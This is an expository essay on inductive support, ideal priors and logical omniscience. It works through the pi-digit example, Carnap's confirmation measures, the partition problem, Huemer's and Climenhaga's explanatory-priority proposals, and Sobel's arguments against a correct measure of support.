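# Ideal priors and bounded agents: inductive support and uncertainty about mathematics

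## Support, belief and the assumption that reasoners know all of logic

Inductive support is the relation between evidence and a hypothesis that the evidence makes more or less probable without settling it. Dark clouds support the hypothesis that it will rain, and a long run of sixes supports the hypothesis that a die is loaded. Philosophers and statisticians commonly measure support with probabilities, and some philosophers hold that each pair of evidence and hypothesis has a correct probability, which a perfect reasoner would see. Actual reasoners, human or artificial, have limited time, memory and computing power, so they miss much of what follows from what they already know, most plainly in mathematics.

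A student knows what pi is and has a program that would print its quadrillionth decimal digit if it ran for long enough, but she has not run it. According to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*, the record calculation of November 2025 took one server 110 days and reached 314 trillion digits, less than a third of the way to that digit. Asked how likely the digit is to be a 7, the student says 1/10, because there are ten candidates and she knows of nothing that favours any of them. It is hard to see how she could do better without running the program, but her answer is a mistake under the standard axioms of probability.

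### The axioms and what follows from them

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the usual axioms in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a version for sentences:

1. No sentence has a probability below 0.
2. Every logical truth, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", has probability 1.
3. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

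The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided that P(B) is above 0. When a fair die lands odd, for instance, the probability that it shows a 1 is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Bayes's theorem comes from writing the probability of "H and E" in two ways, as P(H | E) × P(E) and as P(E | H) × P(H). Dividing by P(E) gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

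Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains either 90 red balls or 30, and the two possibilities start out equally probable. A ball drawn at random is red. The probability of that draw was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the probability that the urn contains 90 red balls rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The initial 0.5 is a prior, a probability from before the evidence came in, and Bayes' theorem doesn't supply it. The probability axioms set specific priors only for logical truths, which get 1, and contradictions, which get 0.

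Three consequences matter for the student. A sentence X and its negation cannot both be true, and "X or not-X" is a logical truth, which has probability 1, so P(X) + P(not-X) = 1. It follows that contradictions have probability 0 and no sentence has a probability above 1. Now suppose A entails B, meaning that A cannot be true while B is false. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so the probability of "A or not-B" is P(A) + 1 − P(B). That sum cannot exceed 1, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). Logically equivalent sentences entail each other, so they have the same probability.

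Let D be the definition of pi together with the ordinary axioms of mathematics, and let S be the sentence that the quadrillionth digit is a 7. D settles the digit, since a run of the student's program amounts to a long proof. So either D entails S, in which case P(S) is at least P(D), or D entails not-S, in which case P(not-S) is at least P(D). Since the student is certain of D, her probability for S must be 1 or 0, and 1/10 is wrong whatever the digit is. She could keep her 1/10 within the axioms of probability only by giving D a probability of 0.9 or less, but nobody is that unsure of what pi is.

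The axioms concern only logic, but they still apply to S, a truth (or falsehood) of mathematics, because D supplies the mathematics and the step from D to S is purely logical. The same problem also arises without any mathematics. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) describes a first-year logic student who has just met truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a logical truth, where the arrow means "if … then". If p is true, the whole formula is true because its last part is. If p is false, then "p → q" is true, "(p → q) → p" is false, and the whole formula is again true. The formula is therefore a logical truth, and the axioms require it to have probability 1 from the start. Yet it is surely not irrational for a beginner to be unsure of it at first and to grow surer as each row of the table comes out true.

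The pi student's probabilities of 1/10 for each of the ten possible digits are coherent on their own, since they add up to 1. She goes wrong by combining them with certainty about D. In *Varieties of Bayesianism*, Weisberg describes a case where a similar conflict does not arise. Lois Lane gives different probabilities to "Superman will save the world today" and "Clark Kent will save the world today", and she may, because the two sentences are separate atoms in her language and no rule of logic connects them. One could also treat S as an atom with no inner structure, but the model would then lose its connection with D and everything else that makes it a statement about pi. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) describes a move of this general kind, which makes an implication "invisible" to the probabilities, and adds that the wider problem has no agreed solution.

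All this assumes what philosophers call logical omniscience, which requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth and to recognize every entailment. The statistician L. J. Savage complained that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must, to comply with the theory, first compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who opened a 1967 paper with Savage's passage, considered the difficulty entirely general.

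Theorists have had reasons to tolerate this assumption. Pettigrew points out that it does no harm in the textbook uses of probability, because somebody who compares two hypotheses about a coin over twenty tosses can survey every logical relation involved. There is also an argument from betting. Suppose that a person with credence p in a claim should pay any price below p dollars for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true. If the digit is in fact a 4, the student will pay nine cents for a ticket on 7 and lose it in every logically possible situation. If the digit is a 7, she will pay 89 cents for a ticket against 7 and is just as certain to lose it. Accepting guaranteed losses looks like a sign of irrationality.

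The argument proves less than it seems to, for a reason Pettigrew credits to Hacking. The student's loss is guaranteed only in the logically possible situations, and she cannot tell which those are. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take her money, but so can one who has seen tomorrow's newspaper, and nobody calls her irrational for losing to the second. Pettigrew still requires logical omniscience of ideal agents with no limits on computation or storage.

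### Credence and support

So far "probability" has meant two different things. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A measure of support is a function that gives the degree to which evidence e supports hypothesis h, whatever anyone believes. *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief* (Climenhaga, 2023) treats support as a mind-independent relation between propositions. Entailment is the limiting case of this relation, since if B entails A, then B supports A to degree 1.

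Hawthorne (2005), in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support*, argues that Bayesians need both credence for making decisions and support for testing hypotheses, and that using credence for both produces the problem of old evidence. Once a scientist is certain of e, P(h and e) equals P(h), so P(h | e) equals P(h), and e can no longer raise the probability of anything. But when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, physicists rightly took the anomaly as strong evidence for the theory, even though astronomers had known about it for decades. A measure of support avoids this problem because it does not depend on what anybody already knew.

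Given this distinction, the claim in the pi case that D supports S to degree 1 or to degree 0 is unobjectionable as a claim about support, because it can be true without anyone doing the calculation. The difficulty arises when support is used to determine what someone ought to believe. Climenhaga proposes, as a first pass, that if B supports A to degree r, then a person whose evidence is B ought to have credence r in A. By that principle, the student ought to have credence 1 or 0 in S, though a server would need many months to find out which. In a footnote, he sets aside as a hard question whether a measure on which entailment is maximal support can guide reasoners who are not omniscient.

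A further claim is that support is "content-determined", meaning that the degree of support depends only on the contents of the two propositions, not on how the world happens to be or who is reasoning. Richard Swinburne, for one, defines logical probability this way. The basic idea of support does not require this claim. Climenhaga notes that one could take support to be a frequency, such as how often propositions like A are true when propositions like B are, which would make it an empirical matter. There may also be more than one measure of support. On the most permissive view he lists, there are many, and a rational agent may follow any of them. On the most demanding view, there is exactly one, and a rational agent's credences must match it given her evidence.

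### Empirical and logical uncertainty

The student is unsure whether it will rain tomorrow because the facts she has leave the matter open, so this uncertainty is empirical. She is also unsure of the digit, but that uncertainty is logical, because the things she already accepts settle it and she has not worked out how. We can tell the two apart by imagining a reasoner with exactly her evidence and complete knowledge of logic, who would know the digit but still be unsure about the rain.

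Her uncertainty about the digit was logical even if she resolves it by observation, such as by looking the digit up in a file that someone else has published. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the contrast with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold whole games in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given deterministic game he knows what every sequence of button presses will put on the screen. Emmy is part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it, and she cannot store even one fully detailed model of it.

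Numbers between 0 and 1 seem to make as much sense for logical uncertainty as for empirical uncertainty. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) measures both by the bets a person would accept on a statement. One of its examples is the proposition that, for each n, at least one digit of pi between the n-th and the n²-th is not a zero. As one verifies this for larger and larger n, confidence in the whole claim should approach 1, because a failure at n = 100 would take 9,899 zeros in a row, and a failure further out would take more. The bets do not determine which rules these numbers should obey, and the paper leaves open that the rules may differ from the axioms of probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the reason to look for other rules, which is that reasoners who respect basic logical constraints cannot be uncertain about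 any logical fact, even a digit of pi as far out as the 87,653rd.

### What "ideal" can mean

People who appeal to an ideal in this debate may mean a correct measure, an all-knowing reasoner or a best procedure. An argument about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

A correct measure is a function that assigns the right degree of support to each pairing of evidence and hypothesis. It could exist even if no mind had ever used it, just as two stars can be a certain distance apart without anyone having measured it.

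An all-knowing reasoner is an imaginary agent with logical omniscience, but that alone does not give her the correct probability measure. Two such reasoners could assign the 90-red urn prior probabilities of 1/2 and 1/100, see the same red ball drawn, and update to 0.75 and about 0.03 without violating the probability axioms. They have far less room to differ in mathematics. Any coherent function that is certain of true axioms of arithmetic assigns 1 to every statement those axioms prove and 0 to every statement they refute. On these statements, it matches a trivial function mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which assigns 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. The trivial function satisfies the probability axioms but is not an adequate interpretation of probability, which must allow values in between.

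A best procedure is a way of forming credences with a given amount of time and memory. Given one minute to consider the digit, the all-knowing reasoner assigns a credence of 0 or 1, whereas a good procedure assigns 1/10 and moves to 0 or 1 if the calculation finishes.

### Computable and limit-computable

A procedure has to be something that a machine could carry out. Mathematicians call a number computable if some program can work it out to any desired precision and then halt, however long that takes. Pi is computable. For an error below one part in a thousand, for example, a short program returns 3.142 and halts. The student's digit is computable too, and only the length of the run prevents her from finding it.

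A number is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that approach it, even if the program can't indicate how close the current guess is. Every computable number is limit-computable, but some limit-computable numbers are not computable. For example, if we number all possible computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define h as a sum that includes 1/2 if program 1 eventually halts, 1/4 if program 2 does, 1/8 if program 3 does, and so on. We can approach h by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps, then the first three for three, and after each round adding up the fractions for the programs that have halted. The total never falls, and it approaches h, but we can't generally tell how close it is. Even if program 1 has been running for a century, it may run forever, or it may halt tomorrow and raise the total by 1/2. A program that could compute h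 to any desired precision could also determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

The distinction matters because a prior can be uncomputable even when every possibility it covers is computable. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in. Faster hardware would help the student with her digit, but it would not let anyone run AIXI, because AIXI itself is uncomputable.

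An ideal prior, in the strict sense, would be the correct measure of support before any empirical evidence. This function would assign a probability to the 90-red urn before anyone had drawn a ball or heard anything about urns. Does such a function exist? If so, can it serve as a standard for people and machines that cannot compute it?

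## Proposals for a measure of support fixed by content alone

Philosophers who believe in a correct measure of support have disagreed since the 1920s about what determines its values. Some have appealed only to the logical form of sentences. Others have appealed to what sentences mean, how simple a hypothesis is, or which propositions would explain others. They also disagree about whether the measure gives exactly one number for each pair of propositions.

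Swinburne (2002), in *Bayes's Theorem*, distinguishes four kinds of probability. A statistical probability is a proportion, such as the share of a coin's tosses that land heads. A physical probability is the extent to which the state of the world predetermines an event. If the world is deterministic, the physical probability that the next toss lands heads is 1 or 0, even though half of all tosses land heads, because the coin's angle, its speed and the air around it determine how it will land. The other two kinds, subjective and logical probability, correspond roughly to credence and to a correct measure of support.

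If all you know about a coin is that its physical probability of landing heads is 0.6, then the logical probability of heads on that evidence is also 0.6, and Swinburne expects everyone to agree. The dispute is about intrinsic probabilities, his name for the support a hypothesis has before any evidence. An ideal prior would specify the intrinsic probability of every hypothesis.

### Keynes's logical relation

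The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the first detailed modern account in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He treated probability as an objective relation between propositions, a partial form of entailment, and did not think that it always has a numerical value. For example, he thought that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no fact about whether rain is more likely than not. Franklin (2001), in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, gives a more extreme case, the probability that the moon is made of green cheese given that the CIA murdered Marilyn Monroe. Franklin thinks this probability has no numerical value because the two propositions are unrelated.

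Keynes thought that we can perceive some probabilities directly. To assign them numbers, he relied on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when nothing favours one over another. He also separated the degree of support from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called weight. A coin that looks symmetrical has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. After about 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability is still 1/2, but it has much more weight, and a short run of heads would hardly change it.

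### Carnap's construction

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate degrees of support, which he called degrees of confirmation. Climenhaga reports that Carnap thought the form of two sentences was enough to determine how strongly one supports the other.

His method starts from a small artificial language. Suppose it has names for three objects and a word for one property, F. A complete description states which objects have F, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. We give each description a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the descriptions that make it true.

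The simplest choice is to give each description a weight of 1/8. Another is to give each possible number of Fs (0, 1, 2 or 3) a weight of 1/4, and then divide that weight equally among the descriptions with that number of Fs. In the table, N stands for an object without F.

| Number of Fs | Descriptions | Weight of each, if descriptions are equal | Weight of each, if numbers of Fs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
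| 3 | FFF | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | FFN, FNF, NFF | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | FNN, NFN, NNF | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | NNN | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two objects turn out to have F, so that only FFF and FFN remain possible. With equal weights on descriptions, the probability that the third object has F is (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. It was also 1/2 before anyone looked, and in a larger universe it would still be 1/2 after a million Fs, so nobody could learn from experience. With equal weights on the number of Fs, the probability is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4. Carnap recommended this second measure in 1950, although Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, notes with regret that Carnap later withdrew his support.

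In 1952 Carnap published a formula that covers both answers and a continuum of others. Suppose that every object belongs to one of k kinds, and that among the n objects seen so far, n_i were of kind i. The probability that the next object is of kind i is

(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ),

where λ (lambda) can be any number from 0 up. In the example, k, n and n_i are all 2. Setting λ = 2 gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4, and as λ grows without limit the answer approaches 1/2. Lambda works like a number of imaginary earlier observations, spread evenly over the kinds. With λ = 10 the two real Fs count for less, and the answer is 7/12. With λ = 0 there are no imaginary observations, and two Fs make a third one certain.

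As evidence accumulates, the probabilities given by small values of λ move closer together. After 98 Fs in a row, the probability that the next case is F is 0.99 with λ = 2 and about 0.95 with λ = 10, though it is still only about 0.75 with λ = 100. But the form of the sentences doesn't determine a value for λ.

Intuitions about particular cases don't settle which measure is right either. Swinburne treats it as obvious that if 60% of a coin's tosses so far have landed heads, the logical probability of heads on the next toss is 0.6. Within Carnap's family, only λ = 0 gives exactly that figure, but that value also makes the next toss certain to land heads after a single head.

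### Requirements that conflict

Pure inductive logic is a branch of mathematical logic that grew out of Carnap's work. Its practitioners state requirements that a rational measure might have to meet, then prove which measures meet them and which combinations of requirements no measure can meet.

One requirement is exchangeability: the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability. Another, from the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, is that the probability that the next object is of kind i should depend only on how many objects one has seen and how many were of kind i. A third is that every finite sequence of observations has a probability above 0. If there are at least three kinds of object, only Carnap's formula with a positive or infinite λ meets all three requirements. With two kinds, Johnson's requirement rules nothing out, because the total and the number of one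 kind already determine the number of the other.

This is a considerable success for the project, since a few modest requirements leave only one number to choose. But the measures that meet these requirements have some unwelcome features.

The first problem concerns laws of nature. With two kinds and λ = 2, the probability that the first n objects are all F is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). "Everything is F" entails that the first n objects are F, so its probability is at most 1/(n + 1) for every n. If there are infinitely many objects, its probability is therefore 0. No finite run of Fs can raise it, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior, which is 0. Every other λ above 0 gives the same result, and Huemer reports that Carnap recognized it as a problem. So no measure can satisfy exchangeability and Johnson's requirement while also giving every consistent generalization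 a positive probability.

Huemer's remedy is to set some probability aside for strict laws. He considers a process that always produces either A or B, and gives 1/4 to a law that it must produce A, 1/4 to a law that it cannot, and 1/2 to everything in between. After 97 As in a row, the law that it must produce A has a probability of 98%. But after a single A, the probability that the next outcome is A is already 83%, which Huemer himself finds hard to believe. With three or more kinds, such a measure also violates Johnson's requirement. Seeing five objects of one kind makes a law that all objects are of that kind likely, while seeing five of mixed kinds rules out every such law, so an unseen kind gets a different probability in the two cases.

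Johnson's requirement also conflicts with the idea that an object is better evidence for similar objects than for dissimilar ones. Suppose that objects can be red or not and round or not, which makes four kinds, and that the first object is red and round. Carnap's formula then gives "red but not round" and "neither red nor round" the same probability for the next object, (λ/4)/(1 + λ). Yet a red ball seems to be better evidence for a red cube than for a blue one.

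Equal weights also make the probabilities depend on vocabulary. In a language whose only property word is "red", equal weights on the number of red objects mean that after one red object, the next has a probability of 2/3 of being red. Adding the word "round" makes four kinds, and equal weights on the possible numbers of each kind correspond to λ = 4. After one object that is red and round, another of that kind has a probability of 2/5 and each other kind has 1/5, so the next object has a probability of 3/5 of being red. The drop from 2/3 to 3/5 comes only from adding the word "round". We can avoid it by keeping λ at 2 in both languages, but then the weights in the larger language are not equal.

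A correct measure may still exist, but if it does, it lacks some feature that looked like a mark of rationality, and its defenders need a reason to give up that feature and keep the others.

### From form to content

The vocabulary problem is awkward for Carnap because support was supposed to hold between propositions, whatever language expresses them. Form also misses connections of meaning. The grammar of "this is red all over" and "this is blue all over" doesn't show that they can't both be true. Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" raises a similar difficulty for induction. Climenhaga reports that more recent defenders tend to think the content of two propositions determines the support between them.

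The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2000) starts from a single probability distribution that measures "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation" (quoted in Climenhaga). A hypothesis's evidential probability for a person is its probability in this distribution given her evidence, which Williamson equates with what she knows. Two people with the same knowledge therefore have the same evidential probabilities. Williamson does not assume that grammatical rules can define the distribution.

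According to McGrew's (2002) review of Swinburne's *Epistemic Justification*, Swinburne defines logical probability as the value that an imaginary reasoner would arrive at. This reasoner sees everything that follows from any proposition and has the correct criteria for inductive reasoning. One can work out the value without experience, from the content of the propositions alone. Swinburne thinks that every proposition has a probability on every other, but usually an inexact one, such as "high" or "more than half".

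The definition needs the phrase "correct criteria" because seeing every entailment does not tell anyone how probable the 90-red urn was at the start. Swinburne looks for the criteria in the practice of scientists, historians and detectives. He collects cases in which they seem to have judged the evidence rightly, adds imaginary cases, and extracts two rules that fit. The first is that a hypothesis has a lower intrinsic probability the greater its scope, meaning the more things it makes claims about and the more precise those claims are. The second is that simplicity raises intrinsic probability. A simple hypothesis postulates few entities and properties, of few kinds, and connects them by few laws with simple mathematics. Hypotheses also count as simpler when their properties are easier to observe. Swinburne finds roughly the same criteria in Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which measures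 simplicity by the length of a computer program.

A simpler hypothesis can have greater scope, which lowers its probability. "The planet moves in a circle" entails "the planet moves in an ellipse", because a circle is a special case of an ellipse, so under the probability axioms the circle cannot have the higher probability. Swinburne instead compares the circle with one particular elongated ellipse. These hypotheses are equally precise, and the circle can be more probable because it is simpler.

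Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, defends an argument for the existence of God that depends heavily on such judgements. He thinks that simplicity matters far more than scope for explanatory hypotheses, and that the hypothesis of God is very simple. As possible values, he gives it an intrinsic probability of 0.01 and its rivals 0.0005, 0.00001 and a very small number. The most general features of the world, which serve as the evidence, have a probability of 1/2 if God exists and 1 on each rival. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of God's existence rises to about 0.005/0.00551, or 91%. If the leading rival also started at 0.01, the result would be about 33%. Critics can reject Swinburne's ranking of simplicity, and with it his conclusion, without breaking any axiom.

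People who agree on what simplicity is still have to decide what to apply it to. Climenhaga (2019), in *The structure of epistemic probabilities*, imagines that either one male bird or a breeding pair reached an island two generations ago, and that every pair has ten chicks, half of them male. The first hypothesis involves one bird in total, and the second involves 2 + 10 + 50 = 62. If simplicity means few entities in the whole history, the pair hypothesis is much less simple, and becomes even less so with each generation. But the later birds are consequences of the first arrivals, and the hypotheses about those arrivals differ by only one bird. Swinburne (2011) likewise bases the probability of a whole world mainly on its highest-level hypotheses and on how well they explain the rest.

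### Whether anyone needs intrinsic probabilities

Swinburne argues that there must be correct criteria of this sort. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite body of data perfectly, just as infinitely many curves pass through a finite set of points. If some of these hypotheses are nevertheless more probable than others, the data can't be the reason. In one of his examples, smokers in a study develop cancer more often than non-smokers. We could also list the smokers' house numbers, and no non-smoker in the sample lives at any of them. Nobody has tested whether living at one of those numbers causes cancer, but everyone rightly ignores the idea. Past experience doesn't justify ignoring it, since a sufficiently complicated world-view, in which house numbers matter in this one area, would fit all past experience too.

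The other contributors to the symposium Swinburne introduced were not persuaded. Elliott Sober held that a hypothesis has no prior probability until we have empirical information about the process that would make it true or false. Without it, he thought, we can only compare how well hypotheses predict the evidence. Colin Howson allowed any priors that obey the probability axioms, and compared them to the premises of a deductive argument.

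Huemer replies to views like Sober's that the usual definition derives P(h | e) from P(h and e) and P(e). If neither of those has a value before any evidence, then P(h | e) has no value either, however rich e is, and no scientific theory is ever probable. This reply depends on that definition, but some philosophers treat conditional probability as basic instead. The reply also doesn't count against Howson, who allows everyone to have priors. Swinburne can object to Howson that the axioms permit too much. Somebody who has seen the sun rise every day of her life can coherently be 99% sure that it will never rise again, provided that she spreads no more than 1% over all the days on which it might. Most people find that crazy, which is a reason to look for further constraints, but a weaker reason to expect them to leave only one measure.

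### The partition problem

The most familiar further constraint is the principle of indifference, but it can give conflicting answers because there is usually more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If we spread probability evenly over side lengths, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre is 1/2. With the same information, we could instead spread probability evenly over volumes, which range from 0 to 1 cubic metre. A cube with a side of half a metre has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so the probability would then be 1/8.

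Swinburne takes a similar case from Keynes. The specific volume of a liquid (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3, so its density lies between 1/3 and 1. If we spread probability evenly over specific volume, the chance that it is at most 2 is 1/2. A specific volume of at most 2 is the same as a density of at least 1/2, but if we spread probability evenly over density, the chance of that is 3/4.

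The problem also occurs with finitely many possibilities. Franklin describes an urn with white, red and blue balls, where the probability of drawing white is 1/3 if we count colours and 1/2 if we count white and non-white. One of these divisions looks more natural than the other, but Carnap's two choices of weights raise the same problem and both look natural. Whether induction works depends on the choice, because equal weights on complete descriptions make learning from experience impossible, while equal weights on the number of Fs make it fairly quick.

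### Explanatory priority

Huemer proposes that we apply the principle of indifference to the possibilities that come first in the order of explanation. Causes come before their effects, for instance, and parts come before wholes. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, and switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. Huemer counts the three possible colours and gives the lamp a 1/3 probability of being on, because the marble's colour explains the lamp's state and not the reverse. This is surely better than counting the lamp's two states and giving it a 1/2 probability of being on.

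Huemer applies the same reasoning to a harder case. Sue drove 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. The probability that she took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread it evenly over times. It is 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speeds, because she had to average at least 66.7 miles per hour. He chooses 2/3, on the grounds that her speed explains how long she took.

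Huemer applies this mainly to induction. Suppose that a process has some fixed objective chance of producing A each time. The chance explains the outcomes, so we should spread probability evenly over the possible chances from 0 to 1, and not over sequences of outcomes. After n As in a row, the probability of another is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Carnap's formula with λ = 2. After two As, this is 3/4, as in the three-object example. Huemer can therefore explain why the measure that permits learning is the right one, which Carnap could not do from form alone.

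Climenhaga generalizes the idea. He says which probabilities are basic but leaves open what determines their values. On his account, the basic probabilities are those of simple propositions given whatever would directly explain them. One of his arguments uses an urn with one black ball and one white ball. An experimenter draws a ball and puts it aside. If it is white, he adds a green ball to the urn before drawing again. The possible sequences are therefore black-white, white-black and white-green. Weighting them equally gives the first draw only a 1/3 probability of being black, but what the experimenter does after the first draw can't affect its outcome. If we instead start with the first draw and then move to the second, black-white gets 1/2 and the other two sequences get 1/4 each.

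These are good results, but they depend on knowing which quantity explains the other. Drivers sometimes choose their speed to finish a trip in a certain time. If Sue did, the time explains the speed, and Huemer's rule gives 1/2 instead of 2/3. The answer for the cube factory likewise depends on its machine, which the problem leaves unspecified. The answer is 1/2 if the machine cuts cubes to a chosen length, and 1/8 if it pours a chosen volume of metal into an adjustable mould.

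In cases like this, Climenhaga averages over the possible orders of explanation. If the two machines are equally probable, the answer for the cubes is the average of 1/2 and 1/8, or 5/16. But a third machine could work from the area of a face, which gives 1/4, and if all three are equally probable, the average is 7/24. The answer now depends on how we divide up the possible machines, which is the partition problem again. For specific volume and density, the rule gives no answer, since each is the reciprocal of the other and neither explains the other. Huemer accepts that in some such cases the probability may be indeterminate.

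Huemer's defence of induction also requires that laws and chances govern events. On the view associated with David Hume, and more recently with David Lewis, laws only summarize the pattern of events, so the events come first in the order of explanation. In that case his rule requires equal weights on sequences of events, which makes it impossible to learn from experience. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the Humean view, but a Humean could equally take it as a reason to reject the rule.

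The cube factory is the more serious case for a measure fixed by content alone, because how the machine works is a fact about the world that appears in neither the hypothesis nor the evidence. For most practical purposes, it's fair to reply that a full statement of the evidence would include this fact. But an ideal prior has to assign a probability before there is any evidence about machines.

### Support without a unique number

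One response to these difficulties is to keep objective support but stop requiring one exact number in every case. Franklin argues that it is enough for logical probability if logical considerations make some priors better than others, and he thinks they do. Someone can find it reasonable to spread probability evenly over the side of a square, and also over its area, without accepting an even spread over the hundredth power of the side. Applied to the cubes, this reasoning leaves a range from 1/8 to 1/2 and excludes the figure of about 1 in 10^30 that the hundredth power would give.

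Franklin also thinks that the odd results of induction from small samples matter less than they seem. Huemer's formula gives the sun a 2/3 probability of rising tomorrow after a single observed sunrise, and Keynes ridiculed numbers of this kind. Franklin replies that almost any rule would look silly with so little evidence, because the answer has hardly any weight and the next few observations will swamp it. In other cases he defends exact numbers, arguing that if 90% of Texans are rich and all we know about Tex is that he is a Texan, the probability that Tex is rich is 0.9.

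Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, makes a different concession by treating support as relative to an ideal perspective, which includes a body of background evidence and a conception of what counts as support. The perspective need not be any actual person's, so support is not merely a matter of opinion. But if more than one conception is acceptable, the contents of the evidence and the hypothesis alone don't determine the degree of support.

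A measure without exact numbers can sometimes settle a practical question. Franklin describes a legal case in which two drivers died in a head-on collision on a straight road, with no witnesses and almost no other evidence. The widow of one driver had to show that the other was more likely than not to have been negligent. By symmetry, it is as likely that only her husband was negligent as that only the other driver was. The other driver was therefore probably negligent if it is more likely that both were negligent than that neither was. A head-on collision on a straight road is hard to explain if neither was negligent, so the court could conclude that the other driver probably was, without putting a number on any of the four possibilities.

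## Sobel's argument and other arguments that no such measure exists

The court in Franklin's example didn't need exact numbers, but it did rely on the fact that a head-on collision on a straight road supports a finding of negligence. Critics of logical probability have argued against such facts about support as well as against the numbers. Some of their arguments show at most that many pairs of propositions have no unique degree of support. Others, if they succeed, show that no proposition supports another because of their content alone.

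### Sobel's dispute with Swinburne

Sobel's *Logic and Theism*, a long study of arguments for and against belief in God, has an appendix on Swinburne's probabilistic case for God. Swinburne's case needs intrinsic probabilities that are correct for everybody, but Sobel often worked with the probabilities of particular people. Oppy explains how Sobel did this when he treated suffering as evidence against a perfect being, in a review article also called *Logic and Theism*. According to Sobel, the suffering we see establishes for a person that there is no perfect being if her probability for that conclusion, given the suffering, is above 0.5. She already knows about the suffering, so the test uses a weakened version of her total evidence that doesn't presuppose it.

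Suppose two people agree that suffering like ours is ten times as probable without a perfect being as with one. One of them starts with a probability of 0.3 that such a being exists and, by Bayes's theorem, ends at 0.3/(0.3 + 7), or about 4%. The other starts at 0.95 and ends at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%, so the suffering doesn't convince him that there is no perfect being. Oppy reports that Sobel expected almost everyone to find the suffering more probable without a perfect being, and notes that a person with a high enough prior can still resist the argument. If there is a correct prior, at least one of these two people started with the wrong one; otherwise, neither has made a mistake.

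The argument below is a reconstruction of this approach's case that no correct measure exists. The wording and the division into premises are not Sobel's.

1. A correct measure of support would give exactly one number to each pair of evidence and hypothesis, and the contents of the pair would fix that number.
2. Logic doesn't fix it, except where the evidence entails or refutes the hypothesis.
3. Criteria such as simplicity don't fix it, because they don't say how much weight they carry.
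4. Nothing else in the contents fixes it.
5. So there is no correct measure.

Sobel also accused Swinburne of a fallacy in combining evidence. The danger is that two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis and yet refute it together. For example, a raffle might have ten tickets, of which two have only a star, two have only a circle, one has both and five are blank. Tickets with exactly one mark win, so a ticket has a 40% chance of winning. Learning that it has a star raises the chance to 2/3, and so does learning that it has a circle, but a ticket with both marks can't win. Koons, in another review of *Logic and Theism*, replies that Swinburne takes the evidence in order, asking at each step whether the next piece is more probable if God exists than if he doesn't, given all the pieces before it. This dispute would arise even if the only probabilities were one person's credences,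 so it has no bearing on whether a correct measure exists.

Swinburne reviewed the book in *Sobel on arguments from design* (2006), and Sobel answered him and two other critics in *To my critics with appreciation* (2006). Swinburne's general account of logical probability, published four years earlier, also provides material for a reply to the reconstructed argument.

### How much simplicity is worth

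The premise about logic is hard to dispute, since logic does not determine the value of λ in Carnap's formula. The claim about simplicity needs more argument, because Swinburne regards the preference for simpler hypotheses as a truth about inductive reasoning, not a matter of taste.

Suppose that only two hypotheses are available, and that the complicated one has two more adjustable constants than the simple one. The data are 30 times as probable on the complicated hypothesis. Alice halves the prior for every extra constant, so she starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the simple hypothesis. The data shift her odds to 30 to 4 in favour of the complicated hypothesis, so she is now about 88% sure of it. Bob divides the prior by ten for every extra constant, so he starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the simple hypothesis. After seeing the same data, he is still about 77% sure of it.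 Both follow the rule that simplicity raises intrinsic probability, and both obey the probability axioms.

Swinburne draws his criteria from expert judgements, and he would use the same judgements to work out how to weigh the criteria against each other. He admits that investigators won't agree about every case, but he expects a great deal of rough agreement, sometimes even about numerical probabilities. For example, he says that if all we know about a coin is that 500 of its 1,000 tosses landed heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is surely 0.5.

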